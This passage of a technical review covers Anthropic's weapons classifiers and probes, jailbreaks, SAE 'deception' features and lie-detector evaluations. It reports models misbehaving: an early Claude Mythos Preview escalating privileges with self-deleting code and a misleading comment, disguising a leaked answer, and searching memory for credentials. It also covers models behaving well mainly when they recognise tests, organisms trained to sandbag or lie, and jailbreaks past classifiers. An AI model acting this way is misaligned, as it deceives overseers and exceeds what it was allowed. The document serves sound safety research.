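| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction is from 150 to 3.5. A newer text classifier and more efficient software contributed roughly a factor of three without a probe. Adding a smaller text classifier in front of the newer one contributed a factor of about 1.8, and replacing that smaller classifier with the probe contributed the remaining factor of eight.

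The last step is easy to check. In the cascade of text classifiers, the first stage used about 77% of the compute, or 21.4 of the 27.8 units, which leaves 6.4 for the second. The probe uses almost no compute and reduced the share of traffic reaching the second stage from about 10% to 5.5%. The second stage should therefore use about 6.4 × 0.55 = 3.5 units, which matches the published figure.

Anthropic estimates that running the system on Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. Sonnet 4.5 needs less computation than Opus 4, so the same classifiers would probably add a larger percentage to it.

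The evidence that the probe improves resistance to human attackers is much weaker. At the previous cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none nearly half the time. The test conditions also differed, because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions after testing the single-exchange classifier, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their scoring lists. The comparison on the 7,000 recorded attempts is better evidence for the probe because all the classifiers were tested on the same attacks, although the attackers were not trying to fool a probe.

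Anthropic says that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. The study does not test this claim separately, because the red teamers attacked the probe and the text classifier together.

The probe did not reduce refusals either. The rate rose from 0.036% to 0.050% when the probe replaced the small text classifier, although the figures come from different periods and different models' traffic. Anthropic's headline comparison is an 87% drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 study, which measured the increase in refusals over an unguarded model and counted conversations instead of queries. The team's implementation of the old design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the apparent improvement predates both the exchange classifier and the probe.

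### Reports from deployment in 2026

Anthropic's later publications describe its weapons classifiers as a whole and do not report the probe's performance. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it has changed the classifiers repeatedly since May 2025 to make them cheaper and more robust. It knew of no universal jailbreak in public circulation during that period, but learned of some privately through its bounty programme and outside red teams. It had fixed all but the most recent, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped.

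In limited tests, many of these jailbreaks seemed to make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues had measured this effect for two attacks on the 2025 design by applying them to ordinary science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore end up with a less capable assistant, though how much less capable probably depends on the attack.

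*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's next risk report, from August 2026, concludes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, finds new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other channels do. This fits what happened with the earlier cascade, which outside experts broke but participants in the bounty programme did not.

Anthropic has also had to address false alarms in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company revised the constitution for a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and retrained its biology classifier to flag many fewer harmless requests than at launch. A low overall flag rate can hide a much higher rate in one field. If 1% of a million queries concern biology and half of the system's 500 flags fall on them, the flag rate is 0.05% overall but 2.5% for biology queries. Anthropic also lets some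 vetted customers use its models without the classifiers, including up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company.

In the most serious failure on record, the blocking classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure, based on the August report. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no alarm could reach a reviewer.

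Anthropic later had another Claude model search the users' messages for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps of this kind exist.

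## Features labelled as deception

Google and Anthropic trained their probes on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Labelled examples of lies are harder to collect because someone has to establish that the model had the right answer but gave a false one.

SAEs seem to offer an easier way to detect or prevent deception because they train without labels. Several contain features that people or automatic labellers have described as deception. If such a feature were active whenever the model lied, an operator could use it to flag lies, and clamping it to zero might make the model honest.

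### Deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found several such features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The features activated most strongly on passages about manipulation, secrecy, betrayal after winning someone's trust, and hiding one's strength while waiting for an opportunity. The passages were mostly about people and companies. One example for the betrayal feature was a complaint that a company introduced advertising once its platform was dominant.

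The team clamped the secrecy feature to five times its maximum activation and let Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Claude then planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. The feature can therefore produce deception, but the clamp was far above the normal range, so the experiment does not show whether the feature plays any part in Claude's ordinary lies.

Templeton and colleagues also used clamping to correct a false statement. When a user asked Claude to forget a word, it normally claimed to have done so, although it cannot delete a word from the text it is processing. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. Clamping this feature to twice its maximum value made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

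In this case study, the team used a single prompt and picked the conflict feature after looking at which features were active. They did not estimate how often either clamp would correct other false statements. The conflict feature would also be a poor detector of deception, because it activates when people are torn between two options, whether or not anyone is lying.

Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring too much from the existence of these features. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. A model that has learned from many stories about betrayal will probably represent betrayal, however it behaves. The team could check whether a concept was present when its feature was active, but found it harder to measure how reliably the feature was active when the concept was present, which would be the recall of a lie detector based on that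 feature.

### Lies in a hidden-role game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined how features labelled as deception behave while a model is lying. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which a minority faction tries to get its hidden leader elected. The prompt gives the model the role of the leader and contains five finished rounds with prewritten speeches. In the sixth round, the other players ask the model which faction it belongs to. It will probably lose the game if it tells the truth but may win if it lies. The rules forbid lying, but according to the prompt nobody enforces this.

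All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, so this result is weaker than it sounds. A model that lied 10% of the time would have a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials. The researchers also told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", and DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that their results are therefore not evidence about spontaneous lying.

To test detection, they used Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2 and searched the automatic labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Four of the features they found had these labels:

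- deception and betrayal
- deception and manipulation
- falsehoods in political speech
- misinformation in news contexts

All four were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature labelled as secrecy in interactions was reliably active, and it might have been just as active if the model had told the truth, because the game's text is full of references to secret roles and hidden loyalties. DeLeeuw and colleagues give no activation rates for honest answers, so neither a false positive rate nor a precise miss rate is available. The SAE had only about 16,000 features, and a larger one might have contained a better candidate.

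DeLeeuw and colleagues ran the clamping experiments on a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, using a control panel supplied by Goodfire. The panel's scale ran from −1, which they describe as complete suppression, to +1, the maximum. They renamed the factions Snails and Slugs to avoid political associations, then adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, secrecy, scheming and identity.

Llama kept falsely claiming to be a Snail whether the team turned a feature for tactical deception up or down. The panel did work for simpler concepts. For example, the team could stop the model from mentioning bananas by adjusting a banana feature.

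DeLeeuw and colleagues found three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but badly damaged the model's coherence. Raising a feature for linking words in formal declarations made the model confess guilt in the style of a public apology. Raising a feature for people being tricked made it lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. Adjusting identity features often made it repeat fragments such as "I am". The researchers concede that some of these breakdowns might have removed the model's ability to play as well as to lie.

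DeLeeuw and colleagues suppressed 100 deception features in Llama without stopping the lies. This result is less informative than the number of features suggests, because holding a feature at zero has no effect if it was already inactive during the lie. They tested for inactive features only in Gemma, so it is unclear how many of the 100 in Llama were active.

Even if a suppressed feature was active, the model could have used other features or information in the reconstruction error, which clamping leaves in place. The researchers, who had no paid computing resources, call their results preliminary and do not report how often Llama lied with and without each adjustment. The SAE is publicly available, so others could repeat the test.

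### Text about deception and the act of deceiving

The inactive features most likely did not activate because they respond to text about deception. An automatic labeller labels a feature using passages that activate it, and in ordinary web text these are mostly stories, news reports and arguments in which someone discusses a deception. "I am a Liberal" contains no such discussion, and it is a lie only because of the role the prompt assigned many paragraphs earlier.

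*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a label that names "an activation regime", meaning where a feature is active, and one that names "a causal axis", meaning what changes when someone adjusts the feature.

A test has to vary the subject of the text and the model's honesty separately. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | The text discusses deception | The text does not |
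|---|---|---|
| **The model is honest** | It accurately summarises a novel about a swindler | It gives a shop's correct opening hours |
| **The model lies** | It misstates the novel's ending to win a bet | It gives the wrong hours to send a customer to a rival |

A feature for the novel would be active for both answers about it, while a feature for lying would be active for the misstated ending and the wrong hours. If a test set contained only honest answers about opening hours and lies about the novel, the feature for the novel would separate them perfectly and look like a feature for lying.

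The test should also include honest mistakes, because a detector of false statements could otherwise be mistaken for a detector of lies. Lies the user requests, as in a game, need a separate category. Gemma may process a false claim in Secret Agenda as a legitimate move, in which case a feature for real dishonesty could correctly remain inactive.

Clamping would then test whether the feature contributes to the lie. Researchers would suppress it only where it is active, count the lies before and after, and repeat the procedure with random features and equally large changes to the activation. They would also have to check that the model still gives sensible answers, because the number of lies would fall even if clamping only made the model repeat "I am".

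DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored labels and compared all the features at once. They gave Llama 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and the feature activations formed separate clusters for answers in which it placed a trade and answers in which it refused. However, the features that differed most had labels such as "Trade execution code patterns" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These features may only reflect that one group of answers contained trade orders, which a text filter could also find.

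Combining many features can recover information that a single labelled feature misses. Moustafa and colleagues did this with probes on Gemma 2 27B, but the probes needed labelled lies for training and mostly failed on kinds of lies that were not in the training data.

### Concealment and confession in a trained model

An independent researcher found a more consistent difference in a model organism, a model that developers train to show a known bad behaviour so that others can test detectors on it. Developers trained this one, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to exploit biases in the model that scored its answers and to conceal this when asked.

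The comparison used 3,573 pairs of replies from the datasets published with the model. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, but one conceals the objective and the other confesses it. The researcher ran each reply through the model, averaged the layer 50 activations over all the reply's tokens, and converted the average into 65,536 SAE features.

Testing so many features would produce thousands of apparent differences by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05. The researcher therefore divided the threshold by the number of features, which gives about 0.00000076. By this standard, 43 features were more active for concealment than for confession. (One of the five features published as examples has a p-value of 0.0000045 and does not meet the standard, so the true count may be slightly lower.)

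With thousands of examples, even a slight difference can produce a very small p-value, so a small p-value does not show that a feature is a good detector. The strongest published feature has a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. If its values roughly followed a bell curve, this would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.58. A probe that combined the 43 features might do better, but the researcher did not train one.

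The result also depends on which tokens the average includes. The difference disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation. The text that both conversations share may have diluted it, as happens with probes that average over long prompts.

Context may also have affected the result. In the published code, the model receives the reply without the question that prompted it, so the whole-conversation test changed both the context available to the model and the tokens in the average. Running the model on the whole conversation but averaging only over the reply would separate these effects. It would also be closer to real monitoring, in which a model always processes the question first.

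The researcher also ran the same replies through the original Llama, which had not been trained to conceal. The table shows how much more active four features were for concealment than for confession. The last feature replicated in other runs but did not meet the strict threshold.

| Feature | Typical text | Trained model | Original Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | Not described | 0.017 | About 0 |
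| 6725 | Stock phrases about being an AI language model | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| 53054 | Praise for the question, followed by a change of subject | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 57634 | Not described | 0.017 | 0.028 |

The original Llama had no hidden objective, so the differences in its column must come from the wording of the replies. Wording accounts for half of the difference for feature 53054 and more than all of it for 57634. Feature 33404 is more interesting because its difference appeared only after training, but it might respond to the style of reply that the training rewarded. The researcher did not clamp any of these features, so their effect on concealment is unknown.

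### Suppressing secrecy in a small model

In one experiment, suppression appeared to work completely. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden and then asked for it. They used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the output of part of a layer from its input. When they suppressed the ten features that appeared most often, the model revealed the word in every case where it had previously withheld it.

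Lim and colleagues call the model's refusal to reveal a password deception, but the model was following an instruction to keep it secret. Refusing to reveal a password is different from making a false statement about it. Two features accounted for much of the result, and their labels, "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", fit withholding information.

The control experiment is also weak because the control groups came from the researchers' own list of 112 features, all of which had already changed an answer in earlier tests. The comparison shows that the ten common features had more influence than others on the list, but it does not rule out that equally strong changes to unrelated features would have revealed the secret.

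Amplifying the ten features made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it, as expected, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had previously withheld it. The 21% may include broken text, because Lim and colleagues counted any answer without the word as deceptive. Broken text cannot explain why the model revealed the word in the other cases, so the label did not reliably predict the effect of amplifying the features.

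### Monitoring features during Claude's training

Anthropic has since used SAE features to search for deception in a model's own behaviour. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report on the model's capabilities and safety tests), Anthropic describes monitoring its training for signs of deception, unsafe behaviour, attempts to exploit the scoring and other problems. The process had four steps:

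1. An automated system compared activations on pairs of contrasting texts to find features for each concept.
2. Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation. It flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1% for a reference set.
3. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as Claude reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
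4. The system looked for concerning behaviour in the remaining groups, and people reviewed the worst.

The third step addresses the difference between writing about deception and deceiving. It also shows that the features alone were not precise enough. By design, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the reference set. With 50 statistically independent features, about 39% of such transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. Anthropic publishes no precision or recall for the process and does not compare it with a text filter on the same transcripts.

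In some published cases, the features were active during the deception itself. In one session, an early version of the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. It designed the code to delete itself afterwards and added a comment saying that this would keep later file comparisons tidy. A reviewer who read only the comment might have accepted that explanation, but features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as the model wrote and ran the code.

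In another session, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database it was not supposed to consult. It submitted the answer and widened the stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active, but here the model also revealed its plan in its written reasoning, where it wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic says it did not observe such cover-ups in the final version.

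An active feature doesn't establish an intention to deceive. In one case, a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting, and the model planned to leave room for the user to add it later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active, although the text mentioned neither. Anthropic checked this with an activation verbaliser, a model that is trained to describe activations in words but can invent details. Its descriptions suggested that the model being studied treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked getting around a check, with no sign that the model considered this wrong.

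While deleting a test file, the model appeared to reason internally about how a grader would react, according to the verbaliser. Anthropic found no SAE feature for this reasoning and suspects that its SAE was too small to have learned one.

Changing these features had effects that one would not predict from their labels. In one session where the model had searched a running program's memory for login credentials, Anthropic added or subtracted the direction of a feature for unsafe and risky code. Subtracting it made the model work by ordinary means without considering the search. Adding a moderate amount also reduced the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other cases, a small addition made the bad action more likely and a larger one made it less likely.

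Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature represents both an action and disapproval of it. Amplifying the feature slightly may evoke the action, while amplifying it strongly triggers a refusal. Something similar might explain why amplifying secrecy features made Qwen reveal its secret, although Lim and colleagues tried only one strength. Operators therefore cannot assume that turning a deception feature down will make a model more honest, or that a larger change will have a larger effect.

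### Suppressing awareness of being tested

A model could also mislead its developers by behaving well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to measure this by suppressing the features involved. During training, features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text had become more active on tests of misconduct. The model also often wrote that it was probably being tested.

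Anthropic steered against ten such features, one at a time, by subtracting the feature's direction from the activations at every token rather than clamping the feature. It did the same with four directions obtained by contrasting prompts about tests with prompts about real situations. The table shows the results on three sets of scenarios meant to elicit misbehaviour.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, without steering | Misconduct without steering | Misconduct with steering |
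|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the invented temptations, every direction made the model mention tests less often. Ten random features, steered equally strongly, reduced these mentions less and caused no misconduct, so damage to the model probably doesn't fully explain the results. But the highest misconduct rates come from the most effective of 14 directions, tested on only 100 prompts, and were still lower than the roughly 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

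The effect also appeared in longer simulated conversations. In one, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to train a system on user data marked "Do Not Use". Suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content led the model to use the data, while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests.

The features nevertheless predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance when the model had not mentioned a test. This result came from 1,000 answers by an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often. Suppressing a feature can therefore change the model's behaviour even if the feature's normal activation is a poor predictor of that behaviour.

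For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used directions from contrasting prompts instead of SAE features. The model's words or the verbaliser's descriptions indicated that it recognised a test in 7.6% of its turns in simulated audits, compared with about 0.3% in real coding sessions at the company. Suppressing the directions in an early version of the model made it moderately more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even with the directions suppressed.

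## Lie detectors tested by the UK AI Security Institute

Many earlier tests of lie detectors used statements that may not have been lies, according to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, June 2026). This study for the UK AI Security Institute compares four detectors, first on models instructed to lie and then on models fine-tuned to lie. None of the four uses SAE features, which did no better than raw activations on the lies told by Gemma 2 27B.

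### False statements and beliefs

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. This excludes honest mistakes and vague or evasive answers. Unlike the everyday definition, theirs does not require an intention to deceive. The model must hold the belief in the conversation where it makes the statement, not only in another conversation.

It can be hard to tell whether a model organism trained to say something false is lying. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. But it may have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex, without any internal sense of saying something false. The output is the same in all three cases. If researchers label every such sentence a lie, a detector that correctly finds no lie gets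 a worse score.

The institute surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The developers of three families had checked only the models' behaviour. One of these families imitates a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Its developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose).

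Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which often describes its own behaviour inaccurately. The institute asked the ordinary Llama 160 questions about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, and 31 of its answers were false confessions. Two newer open models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, gave one and four false confessions respectively. A Llama organism that denies having a hidden goal may therefore be unaware of it.

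### Thirteen models with a secret

The institute trained its own organisms from the two Qwen models, both of which write out their reasoning before they answer. It chose seven hidden behaviours:

- assuming that the user is a woman
- assuming that the user is a man
- underperforming on maths questions asked in English
- inventing citations in answers about AI safety
- promoting itself over other models
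- steering users away from requests that could harm animals
- giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback

Qwen 3.5 did not lie consistently enough about one of these, which left 13 organisms.

To train each model, the researchers wrote a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) describing the behaviour. In it, they told the model to think openly about the behaviour in its reasoning but deny it in its answers. They collected replies to about 2,000 questions, had another model tidy them, and fine-tuned the original model on the replies without the system prompt.

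For example, someone asks the organism that assumes its user is a woman to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. Its reasoning mentions that the user is female, and its translation uses feminine word endings. If the user asks directly what gender they are, the organism writes in its reasoning that it knows the answer but should deny knowing it, and then replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

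The researchers checked for the hidden beliefs in two ways. They discarded replies whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also gave some organisms unfamiliar tasks that called for the belief without asking about it. The gender organisms assumed the intended gender in 60% of these tasks when based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. By comparison, an older organism trained to assume a female user still assumed a male one 23% of the time. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions.

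### How the four detectors work

The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer but not its system prompt. It gives a score from 0 to 10 for its confidence that the model lied, and a score of 8 or more counts as an alarm.

The Apollo probe, based on a method published in 2025, is trained on simple true and false statements. Each statement appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. The training text stops five words before the end of the statement, when the model has not yet said anything true or false, so the probe must learn how the instruction affects the activations. In use, the probe averages its scores over the answer's tokens and excludes the written reasoning.

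To use the Did-You-Lie (DYL) probe, the operator asks the model whether it lied in its last message. The probe scores the activation at the token where the model answers yes or no. Its training conversations are about which country a city is in, and the model either tells the truth, lies and then confesses, or lies and then denies it. The probe cannot rely on the word "no" alone, because the model says "no" after both honest answers and lies.

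The unrelated-questions classifier uses the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. After the model gives an answer, the operator asks it 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to that answer. A linear classifier takes as input the difference between the model's log-probabilities for "yes" and "no" on each question. The method assumes that lying changes how the model answers afterwards.

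The institute trained the probes and this classifier separately for every model, including each organism. It set their thresholds to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

### Prompted lies from 31 models

For the first test, the institute collected about 5,000 answers to trivia questions from each model. The model answered each question under a system prompt that encouraged honesty and under another that gave it a reason to lie, such as pressure, a role to play or a direct order. The test used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Half of the prompts that gave a reason to lie also included an instruction to keep up the lie if challenged.

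Some labels that mark role-played statements as lies are doubtful, because a model may sincerely adopt its character's beliefs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines this problem in published detectors, including the DYL probe.

All four detectors tended to perform better on models that scored higher on a public capability index. The Spearman correlations between balanced accuracy and capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The table shows five of the 31 models.

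| Model | Capability index | Judge | Apollo probe | DYL probe | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| GLM 5.1 | 51 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 42 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The judge scored above 0.9 on 23 of the 31 models but did little better than chance on Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. These two do not write out their reasoning by default, so the judge had only their wrong answers to trivia questions, which could have been honest mistakes. Both probes did much better on these two models. The judge did better on more capable models, but this may be partly because the more capable models in the test write out their reasoning.

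### Results on the trained organisms

For the second test, the researchers asked each organism about its hidden behaviour and about behaviours it did not have. For example, they might ask a gender organism whether it knew the user's gender and then whether it knew the user's age. It would lie about knowing the gender but could honestly deny knowing the age. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
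|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms.

Cooney and colleagues say the figures for prompted lies come from the same underlying models, but their results for individual models do not fit this. The DYL probe scored 0.88 and 0.93 on the two Qwen models, so its real drop may be larger than the table suggests. The unrelated-questions classifier scored only 0.80 and 0.76 on them, so its drop may be smaller.

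The two probes have the same AUROC on the organisms, although the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance. Its scores help separate lies from honest answers, but its threshold is in the wrong place. For example, a probe that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, however well it ranks the remaining answers.

To find out why performance fell, the institute gave the original Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts for the gender secret. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored about 0.5, so they fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The DYL probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the gender organisms.

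### Why the test favours the judge

The researchers kept a lie only if the written reasoning showed what the model believed, and the judge reads the same reasoning. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals the belief in 70 of them. The judge catches 63 of these 70 and none of the other 30, while a probe catches 40% of each group.

| | Judge's recall | Probe's recall |
|---|---|---|
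| All 100 lies | 63% | 40% |
| The 70 lies kept for the test | 90% | 40% |

The researchers also trained the models to discuss their secrets in their reasoning, which adds to this advantage. A model that kept its belief out of its reasoning would probably fool the judge, but the filter would have excluded its lies.

Changing the filter would not fully solve the problem. To show that a model is lying, researchers must find out what it believes, which is a form of lie detection. Any test is therefore limited to lies that some method can already expose. The unfamiliar tasks provide evidence of a belief without relying on the reasoning in the tested reply, but they cannot prove that the model held that belief when it replied.

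Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for lie detectors. They consider it plausible that an auditor could use one alongside other methods to look for signs of trouble. They conclude that no current detector can support the second use, in which a developer claims that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a certain goal. They also did not test models trained to evade the detectors, and such training could lower the scores further.

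### The threshold behind a 96% recall

The 2025 study that introduced the Apollo probe's method reported recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%, according to Cooney and colleagues. They could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the published code. When they set the threshold as it described, recall on the study's role-playing test fell to 73.2%.

The probe scores each reply by averaging the scores of its tokens. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold should be the value that 1% of the harmless replies' averages exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless replies and chose the threshold that 1% of the token scores exceeded.

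A small example with a target of 10% shows how the thresholds can differ. There are ten harmless replies:

| Harmless replies | Tokens in each | Token scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight long replies | 100 | 80 tokens at 0, 20 at 3 | 0.6 |
| One short reply | 5 | All at 6 | 6 |
| Another short reply | 5 | All at 8 | 8 |

The pool contains 810 tokens, only ten of them from the short replies. The 90th percentile of the token scores is 3, so the pooled method sets the threshold there. But both short replies have averages above 3, so the probe flags two of the ten harmless replies, twice the target. Using the reply averages to set the threshold puts it at 6, and the probe then flags only one reply.

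Suppose four lies have average scores of 4, 5, 7 and 9. The probe catches all four with the threshold at 3, but only two with the threshold at 6. The higher recall at 3 came from allowing more false alarms than intended.

The institute does not say why the thresholds differed in the real data, but short replies with high scores are one possible cause. Recall fell after the correction, so the corrected threshold must have been higher, and the original one must have flagged more than 1% of the harmless replies. The error does not affect AUROC.

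### Lies and honest denials in the same words

Liars' Bench, a public benchmark from 2025, allows a broader comparison, with 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models, divided into seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results. Probes trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive had a balanced accuracy near chance on most of the datasets. A judge that read the text did best overall but could not detect lies in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question.

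The benchmark has its own labelling problems. One of its datasets consists of multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly in a neutral setting but incorrectly when the user seems to want to cause harm. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct, and it disagreed with the marked answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. A wrong answer key does not always make the label wrong, because whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes. The institute is unsure how much this problem affects published results.

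False denials of knowledge are useful for testing whether a detector responds to lying or to wording. On Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies about hazardous knowledge were denials, while most honest answers claimed to know. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's activations.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore also analysed a set of replies with identical wording, such as "I do not know the answer," some of which were lies and others true. On these replies they tested two kinds of direction in the activation space that can be found without labelled lies.

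To build a persona direction, they had the model play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They subtracted the average activation for the honest roles from the average for the deceptive roles.

The knowledge direction compares 60 questions that the model can answer with 60 that nobody can, such as unrecorded details about real places. The researchers wrote the same denial into the model's reply after each question and averaged the activations over the reply:

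v = h̄(answerable questions) − h̄(unanswerable questions)

The wording of the reply cancels out, so v should mainly reflect whether the model knows the answer. A reply's score is the dot product of its average activation with the unit vector in the direction of v. A high score for a reply that denies knowing the answer suggests that the model does know it.

The table compares the AUROC of both kinds of direction with that of 1,000 random directions. The last column shows the AUROC that only 2.5% of the random directions exceeded.

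| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Top of the random range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The persona directions clearly beat chance only on Mistral. On Llama, a direction built from roles that feign ignorance mostly detected the wording of a denial. It flagged 95% of the honest denials and 88% of the lies, although it had seemed to perform well on the full dataset.

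The knowledge direction did better on Llama and Mistral, and slightly better on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available and only the opening sentence was identical. The positive results are not conclusive, because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, and the direction may respond to some other difference between those questions. A supervised probe did about as well on Llama, with an AUROC of 0.779.

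The choice of threshold matters a great deal, as it did for the Apollo probe in the institute's test. One of Al Zami and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.936 on the full set of lies about hazardous knowledge, but flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which comes from ordinary Alpaca replies. When the researchers instead set thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, none of their six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on average for any model.

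### Separate probes for separate kinds of lie

Moustafa and colleagues found that probes on Mistral Small, as on Gemma 2 27B, did much better on the kinds of lie they had been trained on. A linear probe trained on other lies averaged an AUROC of 0.47 on four Liars' Bench datasets, while one trained on half of each dataset averaged 0.93 on the other half.

Different kinds of lie may need different probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, after training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. They used the Apollo method and varied the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the facts explained 2.5%. For example, telling the model to conceal something produces a different probe from telling it to bluff.

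The usual instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten test sets, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each set raised the average to 0.797, but this choice used the test results, so the figure overstates how well the probes would work in practice.

In a fairer check, the researchers picked the best probe on half of a test set and ranked the probes again on the other half. The same probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice. They also created test sets for 16 known kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the usual one on 12 of them but ranked in the top three on only eight. Matching a probe to a kind of lie helps, but not reliably, and it requires an operator to know which lies to expect.

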